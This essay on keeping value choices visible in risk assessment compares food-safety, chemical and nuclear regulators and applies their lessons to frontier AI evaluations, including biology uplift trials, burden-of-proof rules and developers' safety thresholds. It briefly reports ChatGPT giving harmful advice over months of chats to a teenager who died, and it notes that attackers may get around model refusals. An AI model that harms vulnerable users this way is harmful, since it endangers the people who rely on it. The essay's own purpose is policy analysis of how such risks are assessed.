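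Kanno, a toxicologist at a Japanese government institute, thinks that filling gaps in the data with plausible assumptions is part of an assessor's job. In this case, an obvious candidate was the linear no-threshold hypothesis, under which every dose, however small, adds risk in proportion to its size. The Japanese public had heard about this hypothesis for years. When experts suddenly introduced a figure that looked like a safe threshold, many people rejected it or were confused, and trust in both government and scientists fell.

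The commission's restraint has a serious defence. If the evidence cannot distinguish between a small risk and none, an assessor who picks a number is presenting a choice about caution as a finding. The Codex principles make decision-makers responsible for deciding how to handle uncertainty, and the health ministry did so. Kanno himself warns that a scientist who drifts into risk management can acquire a reputation for bias that is hard to lose. The commission would have run that risk if it had named a tolerable dose during a national emergency.

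The defence is reasonable but incomplete, because the commission had more than two options. The same Codex principles ask assessors to quantify uncertainty as far as the science allows. The commission could have estimated the number of extra cancers at 1, 10 and 50 millisieverts under both the linear hypothesis and a model with a threshold, and explained that the data could not settle which was right. This would have left the choice to the ministry while telling it what was at stake. It would have been easier if the ministry had instructed the commission beforehand to report results under both models, because the commission would not have had to defend the selection of models as its own. AI assessors will face the same temptation to say only that a risk cannot be assessed, which readers can easily mistake for a finding of safety.

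The commission has also been slow. Kojima and Kasamatsu (2015), in *Regulatory science*, summarise a symposium at which its former chair, Naoko Koizumi, said that separation allows scientific and neutral assessment but may not be the best approach. Another speaker, Hiroshi Yamasaki, who had worked on cancer assessments abroad, complained that the commission set no deadlines and had not reached a conclusion on one possible carcinogen more than ten years after first discussing it. He said EFSA sets itself three to nine weeks for an evaluation and keeps to that schedule. EFSA is also a separate assessor, so the lack of deadlines is a likelier cause of the delays than separation.

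### South Korea's single ministry

South Korea, by contrast, gave most of the work to a single Ministry of Food and Drug Safety in 2013. Several agencies had previously divided the responsibility, but they shared information slowly and gave the public inconsistent messages during scares such as the 2008 contamination of dairy products with melamine. The new ministry sets standards, checks imports, handles recalls and informs the public, although the agriculture and fisheries ministries and local governments still have substantial roles.

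Shen, Ma and colleagues (2026) review the results in *Institutional Integration and Risk-Based Food Safety Governance in South Korea*. They think integration can make a system faster and more coherent, particularly in a crisis, but that outsiders find it harder to see whether the science is independent when the same ministry assesses a risk, chooses the policy and explains it to the public. They recommend that the ministry publish its assessment methods, conflict-of-interest rules, advisory committee membership and the uncertainty in its findings, but they do not think Korea needs to copy EFSA. These recommendations are close to those the National Research Council made to American agencies in 1983.

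The evidence that integration made Korean food safer is weak, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. Reported hepatitis A cases fell from 17,598 in 2019, when contaminated salted clams caused an outbreak, to 3,989 in 2020. The authorities had traced and recalled the clams, but 2020 was also the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and vaccination, hygiene and reporting may all have changed. One of the system's most impressive tools blocks the sale of recalled products when a shop assistant scans the barcode, and more than 40,000 shops have used it. But it dates from 2009, four years before the new ministry, so its creation was not a result of integration.

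Korean inspectors can act on a pesticide without waiting for a full assessment. If Korea has set no specific limit for a pesticide on a particular crop, a default of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram applies, and exporters who want a higher limit have to supply data. Japan and the EU have similar defaults, so a country can use one whether or not it separates assessment from decisions.

### Political pressure in France and the United States

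France is a better test of what happens when an assessor gains the power to decide. Its food, environmental and occupational health agency, ANSES, used to assess pesticide products while the agriculture ministry decided whether farmers could use them. A law of October 2014 transferred those decisions to ANSES from July 2015. France thereby gave up what Codex terms institutional separation, but it retained functional separation because ANSES kept evaluation and authorisation in different departments under the same director general.

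In February 2023, ANSES announced that it would withdraw authorisation for the main uses of S-metolachlor, a weedkiller whose breakdown products contaminate groundwater. The agriculture minister publicly asked the agency to reconsider, but it went ahead in April. Under the old system, the minister's own department would have made the decision, and he could have kept the weedkiller on sale without a public dispute. People who want scientific findings to have consequences will count this in favour of the transfer. But an unelected agency also imposed costs on farmers against the wishes of an elected government, which is what the European Commission had worried about in 2000. A single dispute cannot show whether the power to decide has changed how ANSES assesses pesticides. It does show that this power draws political pressure towards the agency, which makes the separation between its departments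 harder to maintain.

An assessor without decision-making power can also come under attack. The US Environmental Protection Agency set up its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) in 1985 to estimate the toxicity of chemicals. Regulators in the agency's other offices and in the states use its figures, but IRIS sat in the research office and wrote no rules. Early in 2025, Republicans in Congress introduced a bill to stop the agency from using IRIS assessments in regulation, and in July the agency announced that it would close the research office. Separation from the rule-writers made IRIS easier to attack, because an administration can reorganise a research office much faster than it can repeal the rules that rest on its work. Integrated assessors are not necessarily safer, since officials can weaken them too, and less visibly, by editing a draft or reassigning a scientist. The moves against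 IRIS were public, but publicity alone does not protect an assessor whose budget and existence depend on the people its findings inconvenience.

### Why deciders came back into the framing

While the EU was separating risk assessors from decision-makers, American advisers were trying to bring them closer together when choosing the questions an assessment should answer. In 1996, a National Research Council committee argued in *Understanding Risk* that a technically sound assessment can still be useless if it answers a question that does not matter to the decision. The committee wanted scientists to first discuss what to analyse with officials and the people affected, then alternate between analysis and further discussion.

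The Council's 2009 report, *Science and Decisions*, applied this to the Environmental Protection Agency. Sexton and Linder (2010), in *The Role of Cumulative Risk Assessment in Decisions about Environmental Justice*, describe its advice on assessing the combined effect of many hazards on a community. The Council thought such assessments should focus on how the available options differ. Suppose a city can reduce traffic fumes but not pollen. Its assessors should study the fumes, and include pollen only if it changes the harm the fumes do. To do this, they need someone to tell them which options are available, as the 1983 committee had pointed out.

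The 2009 committee also wanted to keep the core of a framework that the agency published in 2003. In that framework, assessors, deciders and other interested people first agree on the goals and scope of an assessment and on a plan for the analysis. Assessors then estimate exposures and risks and explain how much confidence the estimates deserve. Deciders thus have a formal role in choosing the question, well before there are any results.

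Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues (2018) observe in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* that this kind of cooperation blurs the line between assessment and management. The worry is legitimate, because whoever frames the question has a good deal of influence over the answer. One British agriculture official told the BSE inquiry that the key to using an outside committee was "who is on it, and the nature of their investigations". A decision-maker can get a reassuring assessment without editing it, by asking only about hazards that are already under control.

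Making the framing of an assessment public is a better protection than keeping decision-makers out of it. Excluding them would not remove their influence, because somebody has to commission the work and say what it is for. If the question, the options under consideration and the reasons for leaving anything out are published before the assessment starts, the assessors can object to a question that is too narrow, and outsiders can see whether anyone listened.

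## Finding the value choices inside a technical assessment

Assessors still have many choices to make even when the question is published in advance. The National Research Council's 1983 committee pointed to one, which curve to use for estimating cancer risks at low doses. Assessors of a frontier AI model make at least six: which harms they test for, whose misuse they imagine, what they compare the model with, how hard they try to draw out a capability, where they put the burden of proof, and how they word the verdict. A reader can find these choices and see who gains and loses from each without being able to run the tests.

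### Why evidence alone does not deliver a verdict

Some philosophers argue that nobody can accept a scientific claim on evidence alone. Richard Rudner made the case in 1953, and Heather Douglas and others have since applied it to the science behind regulation. They call it the argument from inductive risk. Applied to the claim that a model does not help novices make a biological weapon, it goes like this:

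1. Evidence never proves such a claim conclusively. Any trial covers only some people, some tasks and one version of the model.
2. Anyone who accepts or rejects the claim therefore risks being wrong.
3. The two errors have different costs. Wrongly accepting the claim exposes the public to an attack, while wrongly rejecting it may deny researchers and other customers a useful model.
4. How much evidence is enough should depend on how bad each error would be.
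5. Comparing those costs is a value judgement, so accepting the claim involves values too.

In June 1988, James Hansen told the US Congress that he had "a high degree of confidence" that the greenhouse effect was already warming the planet. Elliott (2019) recounts in *Managing value‐laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment* that many other climate scientists were not ready to say so. Hansen thought the possible harm was too serious to keep waiting, while one critic feared that a pause in the warming could derail policy. Elliott adds that their judgements would have been value-laden even if none of them had thought about the consequences, because the evidence was inconclusive and the result would affect other people.

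MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, rejects the argument and defends the ideal of a neutral assessor. He builds on Richard Jeffrey's 1956 reply that scientists need not accept or reject claims at all, because they can report how probable each one is. An AI assessor might report a 15% chance that a model raises novices' success rate by more than 10 percentage points. The decider would then judge whether that chance is tolerable.

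MacGillivray also thinks assessors are badly placed to weigh the errors, because the harm an error does depends on how the decision-maker responds. To adapt his example, overestimating a flood risk matters much less if the response is a better evacuation plan than if it is moving a town. Similarly, overestimating the danger of an AI model matters less if the developer monitors suspicious accounts than if it withdraws the model. He complains that supporters of the argument tend to treat excessive regulation as only a cost to industry, when it can also use up public money that would have done more good elsewhere.

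Douglas replies that values come in earlier. Before assessors can calculate a probability, they have to decide how to interpret ambiguous data, how to weigh conflicting studies and which model to fit. MacGillivray answers that assessors don't have to settle on a single option. They can run several models, show how the estimate changes with the assumptions, and pass the whole range to a decision analysis in which the values are explicit. He admits that this takes a lot of resources and rarely captures every source of uncertainty.

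His answer works better for analysing data than for collecting them. An assessor can easily fit three models to one set of results. But if a trial recruited only students, no reanalysis will show how trained biologists would have done. Elliott similarly argues that scientists who disagree with the types of data in a study usually have to do a new one. Assigning probabilities also requires a list of possible outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing frontier AI risks, argues that nobody can fully list the events that matter, which makes probabilities much less meaningful.

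Elliott therefore proposes managing values rather than trying to keep them out. He wants assessors to be as open as possible about their data, methods and assumptions, to make choices that reflect widely shared priorities, and to involve the people affected. American and European procedures for industrial chemicals, for example, usually lean towards overestimating the risk because public health is a major priority. He acknowledges that nobody can disclose every judgement, that people disagree about priorities, and that the outcome of a consultation depends heavily on who takes part.

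The two positions lead to much the same practice for someone designing an AI assessment. Where possible, assessors should show the result under several reasonable choices and let the decision-maker choose among them. Where they can run only one version of a test, someone has to choose it beforehand. MacGillivray himself doubts that scientists have the authority to weigh social consequences, which is a good reason not to leave that choice to the assessor alone. A written assessment policy can settle it in advance.

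### Marking up an assessment

Elliott calls a judgement value-laden when logic and evidence do not entirely settle it and it has ethically or socially important consequences. That definition can be turned into a procedure for reading an assessment, starting from the verdict and working back to the design of the tests:

1. Copy out the verdict, the findings that support it, and the decisions about method behind each finding.
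2. For each item, ask whether a competent assessor with the same evidence could have chosen differently. Mark it if so.
3. Next to each mark, write the most reasonable alternative and who would be better or worse off under it.
4. Work out whether the alternative would change the verdict, or ask the assessor to do so. If it would, or if nobody can tell, the decider needs to know.

The list of harms is a good place to begin, because testers are unlikely to find a danger they never look for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that developers' safety frameworks concentrate on a similar set of dangers, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and pay less attention to how people will get access to a model and use it. The paper describes the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, after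 months of separate chats in which ChatGPT gave harmful advice. Tests based on short exchanges can miss that kind of harm. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that a narrow focus on models also limits whose expertise counts, because it suits the technical specialists AI companies already employ.

A short list of harms therefore disadvantages people whose injuries build up slowly or come from ordinary use, such as vulnerable teenagers and victims of discrimination. But with a long list, an assessor who has a month and a fixed budget will have less time for each danger, including a rare catastrophe that could kill far more people.

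The choice of which attacker to imagine matters as much as the choice of harm. If testers recruit only novices, they could miss the danger of a model that mainly helps people with some laboratory training, and the victims of an attack would suffer for it. If they imagine a trained biologist instead, dangerous help is harder to tell from ordinary research help, so legitimate biologists are more likely to lose access. Assumptions about the attacker's money, patience and accomplices have similar effects. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so a reader may have to infer the imagined attacker from the people the testers recruited.

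Assessors then need a baseline, because they usually want to know how much risk a model adds. Developers have compared their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. Suppose that 5% of novices could complete a dangerous task without AI, and that each new model adds 3 percentage points. Compared with its predecessor, each model looks only slightly more dangerous, but after five models the success rate has risen to 20%. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" dynamic.

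A moving baseline favours developers, especially those that release after their rivals, and leaves the public with the accumulated risk. A fixed baseline without AI makes that risk visible. It could also keep a model off the market when equally dangerous ones are already on sale, which would deprive customers of the model for little gain in safety. For automated tests, reporting both comparisons takes very little extra work.

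Testers can also vary in how hard they try to find out what a model can do. They may give it less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have. When a test involves people, their skill with AI also affects the result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without access to language models on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

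Even scoring refusals involves a choice. On a virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave a model zero whenever it refused to answer. This fairly measures what an ordinary user would get, but an attacker who got around the refusal would get more.

Half-hearted testing makes a model look safer than it will be when skilled people use it, which benefits the developer and endangers potential victims. Very thorough testing can reveal a danger that only a few experts could cause. A decision-maker may be right to restrict the model for that reason, but everyone else then loses access too.

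### One result under two burdens of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. Suppose 150 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one. All of them can use the internet, and half also get an AI model. With the model, 10 of 75 succeed (13.3%), compared with 6 of 75 (8%) without it. The difference is 5.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4.5 to +15.2. The model might hinder novices somewhat, or it might nearly triple their success rate.

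One decision-maker restricts a model only if a trial proves uplift, the increase in success that the model provides. Proof would require the whole interval to be above zero, and it isn't, so this decision-maker releases the model. A second decision-maker releases a model only if the trial rules out an uplift of more than 10 points. The interval extends to 15.2, so this one keeps the model restricted. The two agree on every number, and neither has made a statistical mistake.

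A small or careless trial disadvantages potential victims under the first rule, and the developer and its customers under the second. The first rule also gives developers little reason to pay for a large trial, because a small one rarely proves anything. The second gives them a reason to recruit enough participants to rule out a harmful effect.

Either rule can be the stricter one, depending on the trial's results. Suppose a trial five times as large finds the same success rates, 50 of 375 with the model and 30 of 375 without. The interval narrows to between +0.9 and +9.7 points. All of it is above zero, which proves uplift, so the first decider restricts the model. All of it is also below 10 points, so the second decider releases the model. The first rule treats any proven uplift as too much, while the second tolerates up to 10 points, so each rule contains a view of acceptable risk.

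MacGillivray's advice is most useful here. An assessor who reports only that the model "passed" has already chosen the rule. The assessor can instead publish the success rates and the interval, and leave that choice to the decider.

### The wording of the verdict

An assessor could summarise the smaller invented trial in any of these ways:

- The trial found no statistically significant uplift.
- Novices with the model succeeded two-thirds more often.
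- The trial could not rule out an uplift of 15 percentage points.
- Even with the model, 87% of novices failed.

All four are true, but a minister who reads only the first will probably be reassured, and one who reads only the second may be alarmed. Reassuring wording helps the developer but puts potential victims at risk if the reassurance is wrong, while alarming wording can deprive customers of a useful model. The safest summary gives both success rates and the interval in the same sentence, even if it is harder to read.

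Definitions can have the same effect as emphasis. Elliott describes a long dispute over "endocrine disruptors", chemicals that affect the hormone system. In the mid-1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency defined them as substances that interfere with natural hormones. The EU and the World Health Organization counted only substances that cause adverse health effects. The same evidence could therefore qualify a chemical as an endocrine disruptor under the American definition but not under the other. An early US National Academy of Sciences report preferred "hormonally active agents" on the grounds that the usual term prejudged the outcome.

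AI assessments raise this problem too, in phrases such as "meaningful uplift". If the term covers any measurable help with building a weapon, many models will qualify and their users will face more restrictions. If it covers only help that lets a novice finish one, a model could speed up most of the work without qualifying. A reader should look for the definition and check whether the assessors wrote it before they saw the results. Turning the verdict into a score does not solve the problem. Ziosi and colleagues caution that a number can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is.

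### A real trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial much like the invented one, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

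The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though none involved a dangerous virus. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The judges did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference of −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to +6.9). On this measure, the trial would satisfy both deciders in the invented example.

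A third decider might object that 10 points is a very generous limit when only 6.6% of people succeed without AI. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because the interval includes 2, a decider who wanted to rule out a doubling would keep the models restricted. The choice between a difference and a ratio is easy to overlook, but it changes the decision in this case.

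The result also depends on the choice of task. On cell culture alone, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The gap was wider among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions.

| Result | Uplift in points (95% interval) | Restrict only if the trial proves uplift | Release only if the trial rules out uplift above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented trial, 75 per group | +5.3 (−4.5 to +15.2) | Release | Restrict |
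| Invented trial, 375 per group | +5.3 (+0.9 to +9.7) | Restrict | Release |
| Hong and colleagues, all three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) | Release | Release |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture, everyone | +13.6 (−1.8 to +28.1) | Release | Restrict |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture, regular attenders | +17.2 (+1.5 to +31.8) | Restrict | Restrict |

There is a good statistical reason to count everyone, because leaving out the people who stopped coming can upset the balance that random assignment creates. But a determined attacker would persist, so the people who kept coming may be a better guide to that threat. However, the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a single positive result less convincing.

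Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the participants started, to avoid picking a convenient result later. After the study ended, but before they learned who had used AI, they lowered the standard for success in producing the virus. They did so because they had given participants too little material to meet the original standard.

The trial's main weakness is that few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have missed an effect that many decision-makers would consider important.

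There were also signs outside the main measure that AI helped. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

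Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with AI models from roughly the same period. On their computer-based problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The two studies are compatible, because answering hard biology questions is different from keeping cells alive for weeks. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. An assessor worried about an amateur working alone should give more weight to the laboratory trial, but the computer-based study becomes more relevant if the amateur can plan the work and pay a technician to do it.

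The laboratory trial is good evidence against a very large effect on the full set of core tasks for novices using mid-2025 models under these conditions. The upper end of the interval is well below the 21.6-point uplift that the researchers had planned for. The trial does not rule out a smaller effect, and it provides little evidence about experts. It also does not show that a novice could make a virus outside the trial, where they would not be given an equipped laboratory or work already divided into separate tasks.

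The trial's null result does not set an upper limit on what later models can do, although a finding that the 2025 models helped novices a great deal would have been a reason to expect at least as much from their successors. Many participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents, and a later model that makes fewer such mistakes would remove that obstacle. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools have already reduced such errors, and they warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

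The users are changing too. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. More practice might help, although the heaviest AI users in this trial were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

The result for the group without AI should stay useful longer because it depends less on which model is current. If about 6.6% of novices can complete the core tasks with only the internet, a standard calculation suggests that a new trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. An assessor who can't afford a trial that large could choose tasks that more novices finish, but would have to explain why success at those tasks is a good guide to the danger.

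## Setting thresholds and default assumptions before testing

A decider can make most of the value choices in an assessment before anyone runs a test. They are still value choices, but the decider is accountable for them and doesn't yet know which choices would favor a particular model. The decider can write most of them down as thresholds and default assumptions. Default assumptions tell assessors what to do when there isn't enough evidence.

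### Defaults and exceptions

The National Research Council's 1983 committee called its version of these defaults "inference guidelines". The National Academies summary of its report defines one as an "explicit statement of a predetermined choice" among methods of estimating human risk from inadequate data. A guideline might specify which curve assessors should use to estimate risk at low doses. Without it, they choose a curve for each chemical, and the maker of a chemical judged risky has a reason to argue for a different curve.

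The committee wanted all federal agencies to use the same guidelines at every step of an assessment. It also asked Congress for a permanent scientific board to draft the guidelines, revise them periodically and study how well they worked. Several agencies had already developed common guidelines on cancer-causing chemicals, which a presidential council adopted in 1979, but those guidelines were short-lived.

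Deciding when an assessor may depart from a default is hard. Suppose the default treats any chemical that causes tumours in rats as a likely danger to people, and a company shows that the tumours depend on a protein that humans lack. An assessor who must still apply the default will get the answer wrong. But if any plausible argument is enough for an exception, companies will produce one for every chemical, and the agency will again have to decide case by case.

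The 1983 committee wanted guidelines to leave room for unusual evidence but did not say how strong that evidence had to be. In 1994, another Council committee reviewed how the Environmental Protection Agency assessed 189 air pollutants. It supported the use of defaults but worried about improvised, undocumented exceptions. It asked the agency to identify each default it used, explain the science and policy behind it, and adopt more formal criteria for departing from it. The Council's 2009 committee proposed that an alternative should be clearly superior to the default before the agency adopted it.

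That seems about right because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the exception. It should apply in both directions, so an assessor can also depart from a default that makes something look too safe.

AI assessors need defaults of this kind. A decider could instruct assessors to assume that attackers can get around a model's refusals, and so to test a version of the model that does not refuse. In the same document, the decider could specify what would justify an exception, such as 200 hours of unsuccessful attempts by skilled outside testers. The number 200 is arbitrary, but it is much easier to defend if the decider chose it before the testers started.

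### How safe is safe enough?

Defaults affect the estimate of a risk, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set that level for nuclear power in 1986. Partly because the NRC had so much difficulty, its experience is probably the best model for AI.

Congress had required "adequate protection" from reactors since 1954 but had never defined the term. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, regulators for years judged plants safe without saying how much risk they were accepting. They had no method for estimating that risk until 1975. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the commission's expert advisory committee called for numerical goals, and in October 1980 the committee proposed a trial set. It treated choosing the limits as a mainly social and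 political task, separate from the technical task of estimating the risk.

The commission took almost six more years to settle on a policy. In 1981, it held two workshops with people from industry, public interest groups and universities. It published a draft for comment in February 1982 and a revised version in March 1983. It then tried out the revised version for two years without using it to license plants. During the trial, staff compared the goals with a few past decisions and found them generally consistent, although this depended on how staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty.

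The final policy from August 1986 starts with two qualitative goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The policy then uses numbers to define these goals more precisely.

| What the number limits | Limit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person within 1 mile | 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from other accidents | Objective in the 1986 policy |
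| Risk of cancer death from the plant's operation, for people within 10 miles | 0.1% of the risk of cancer death from all other causes | Objective in the 1986 policy |
| Large release of radioactive material | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 per year of reactor operation | Guideline that the 1986 policy proposed for staff to examine |
| Core melt or severe core damage | Less than 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation | In the 1983 trial, left out in 1986, endorsed as a benchmark in 1990 |

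If other accidents kill about 1 American in 2,000 each year, the first objective limits a neighbour's annual risk of prompt death to 1 in 2 million. The commission explained that 0.1% was low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about it. Someone who knows nothing about reactors can understand that reasoning and disagree with it.

### Where the numbers gave trouble

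The commission set a limit on large releases before it had defined "large release". In 1989, its staff suggested counting any release that could kill someone off the site soon afterwards. They spent several years trying to convert this definition into a quantity of radioactive material. By 1993, they had concluded that any definition, combined with a frequency of 1 in a million, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The commission let them stop, and they instead used limits on core damage and on the chance that the containment building would then fail.

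The estimates were also too uncertain for the commission to use the goals as licensing requirements, as it confirmed in 1990. It used them to judge whether its regulations were strict enough in general. Each plant had to comply with the regulations, but it could miss a goal and keep its licence.

For AI, the most important gap in the nuclear goals is sabotage. The 1983 version left it out because the commission saw no basis for measuring the risk. Engineers can estimate accident rates from equipment failures, but a saboteur picks the weakest point and adapts. Much of the concern about frontier AI is about deliberate misuse, so an AI regulator who copied the nuclear goals would face this problem from the beginning.

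### What AI developers' thresholds specify

Ziosi and colleagues give two more examples of numerical limits. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. A public authority sets the limit in both industries, whereas AI developers mostly set their own, in documents they call safety frameworks.

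*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of these documents against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. Anthropic did best with 34%, Cohere worst with 8%, and the median was 18%. The exact scores don't mean much, because they involve subjective judgement and measure what a company has written down, which may differ from what it does. The researchers also work for SaferAI, which helped to write the third-placed framework, from the Emirati company G42.

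None of the 12 companies studied stated an acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity, and none documented how it had decided what was acceptable. Some did specify a level of harm. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. But a limit on severity alone doesn't show whether the company would accept a 1 in 100 chance of such an event or only 1 in a million.

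| Developer | Who makes the final decision | A change between versions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal group; the board can reverse it | The 2025 version dropped the two lowest of four thresholds |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Version 3 removed the commitment to pause unilaterally |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Version 3.0 allowed the company to weigh its risk against competitors' when deciding on deployment |
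| xAI | Not clearly specified | The August 2025 version no longer committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards |

The table mostly follows Stelling and colleagues, who quote Anthropic's decision rule from the version before version 3. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* says OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium thresholds and argues that they had helped people think about how models compared. In all four cases, the company that wants to release the model also writes the threshold and can change it. At Anthropic, the board approves changes after consulting a separate trust, which is a real but internal check.

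Most of the thresholds describe what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability is only a proxy for risk, because risk also depends on things outside the model, such as who might attack and how well defended the targets are. For example, if companies that make DNA to order stopped screening their customers, every biology model would become more dangerous without crossing any threshold. The EU's code of practice asks for a safety margin to allow for weak testing, later improvements to a model and safeguards that fail, but they found that developers often leave it out. The frameworks also don't usually explain how to judge a model that comes just under the limit for several dangers at once.

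Developers have a reasonable defence for basing thresholds on capability rather than risk. They can test a capability, but estimating how many people will try to misuse a model involves a lot of guesswork, which is why the nuclear regulators left out sabotage. Those regulators also used core damage as a proxy for deaths, but their advisers insisted that each lower-level limit be consistent with the one above it, up to the health objectives. Most AI developers have published the lower-level limit without stating what it is supposed to achieve. A developer, or preferably a public authority, could first state the acceptable risk and then explain why a given capability threshold should keep the risk below that level. The explanation would be rough, but outsiders could criticise it.

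### OpenAI's Critical threshold in August 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted this definition and announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached it.

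The threshold worked in one important respect, because OpenAI applied it to its own model despite the considerable burden. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and introduced new monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

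The framework gave less guidance on what should happen next. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model even during development, and lets the company's leadership accept or reject its internal advisers' view of what is sufficient. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version had not yet specified the response to a Critical model. OpenAI therefore had to work out many of the details after it had the result, when delay already had serious drawbacks.

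The law may not fix this. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Such a law makes existing promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to make weaker or vaguer promises. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit the California and EU rules. OpenAI (2026) says its older framework is still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

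### Naming the statistic

Even a numerical limit can be ambiguous. Suppose a decider will accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model enables an attack that kills at least 100 people. The assessors' best guess is 1 in 30,000, and they are 90% confident that the risk lies between 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 3,000.

The assessors describe their uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. This is a common choice for quantities known only to within some factor. The median is 1 in 30,000, so they think the true risk is as likely to be above that figure as below it.

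The mean is higher because the distribution has a long tail of large risks. Each end of the interval is a factor of 10 from the median, so the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is ln(10) / 1.645, or about 1.40. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), which is about 2.66 here, so the mean is about 1 in 11,000.

| Statistic that the rule names | Estimate | Result against a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
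|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 30,000 | Pass |
| Mean | About 1 in 11,000 | Pass, narrowly |
| Upper end of the 90% interval | 1 in 3,000 | Fail |

If the rule requires only that the risk be below 1 in 10,000, the developer can quote the median and a critic can quote the upper end of the estimated range, and both would be reporting the assessment correctly. The decision-maker therefore has to choose the statistic before seeing the estimate and specify it in the rule.

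With this much uncertainty, a model passes on the median at 1 in 10,000, but it would need a median of 1 in 100,000 to pass on the upper end, which makes the second rule ten times as strict. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, warned in 1981 that its proposed nuclear limits were intended for mean estimates and that more cautious estimates would call for higher limits.

The NRC chose the mean, which is sensible for a decision-maker who wants to limit the expected number of disasters across many reactors or models. A decision-maker who wants to be fairly sure that a particular model is below the limit should use the upper end, because in this example there is still about a 22% chance that the true risk exceeds 1 in 10,000. The median is a poor safety rule because it stays the same however bad the worst possibilities are.

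The mean depends on how much uncertainty the assessors admit. If they widened the interval slightly, to between 1 in 360,000 and 1 in 2,500, the median would not change but the mean would rise to about 1 in 9,600, and the model would fail. An assessor under pressure could get the model to pass by reporting a slightly narrower interval. The decider should therefore also fix in advance how assessors produce the interval, for example by specifying how they select experts and combine their answers.

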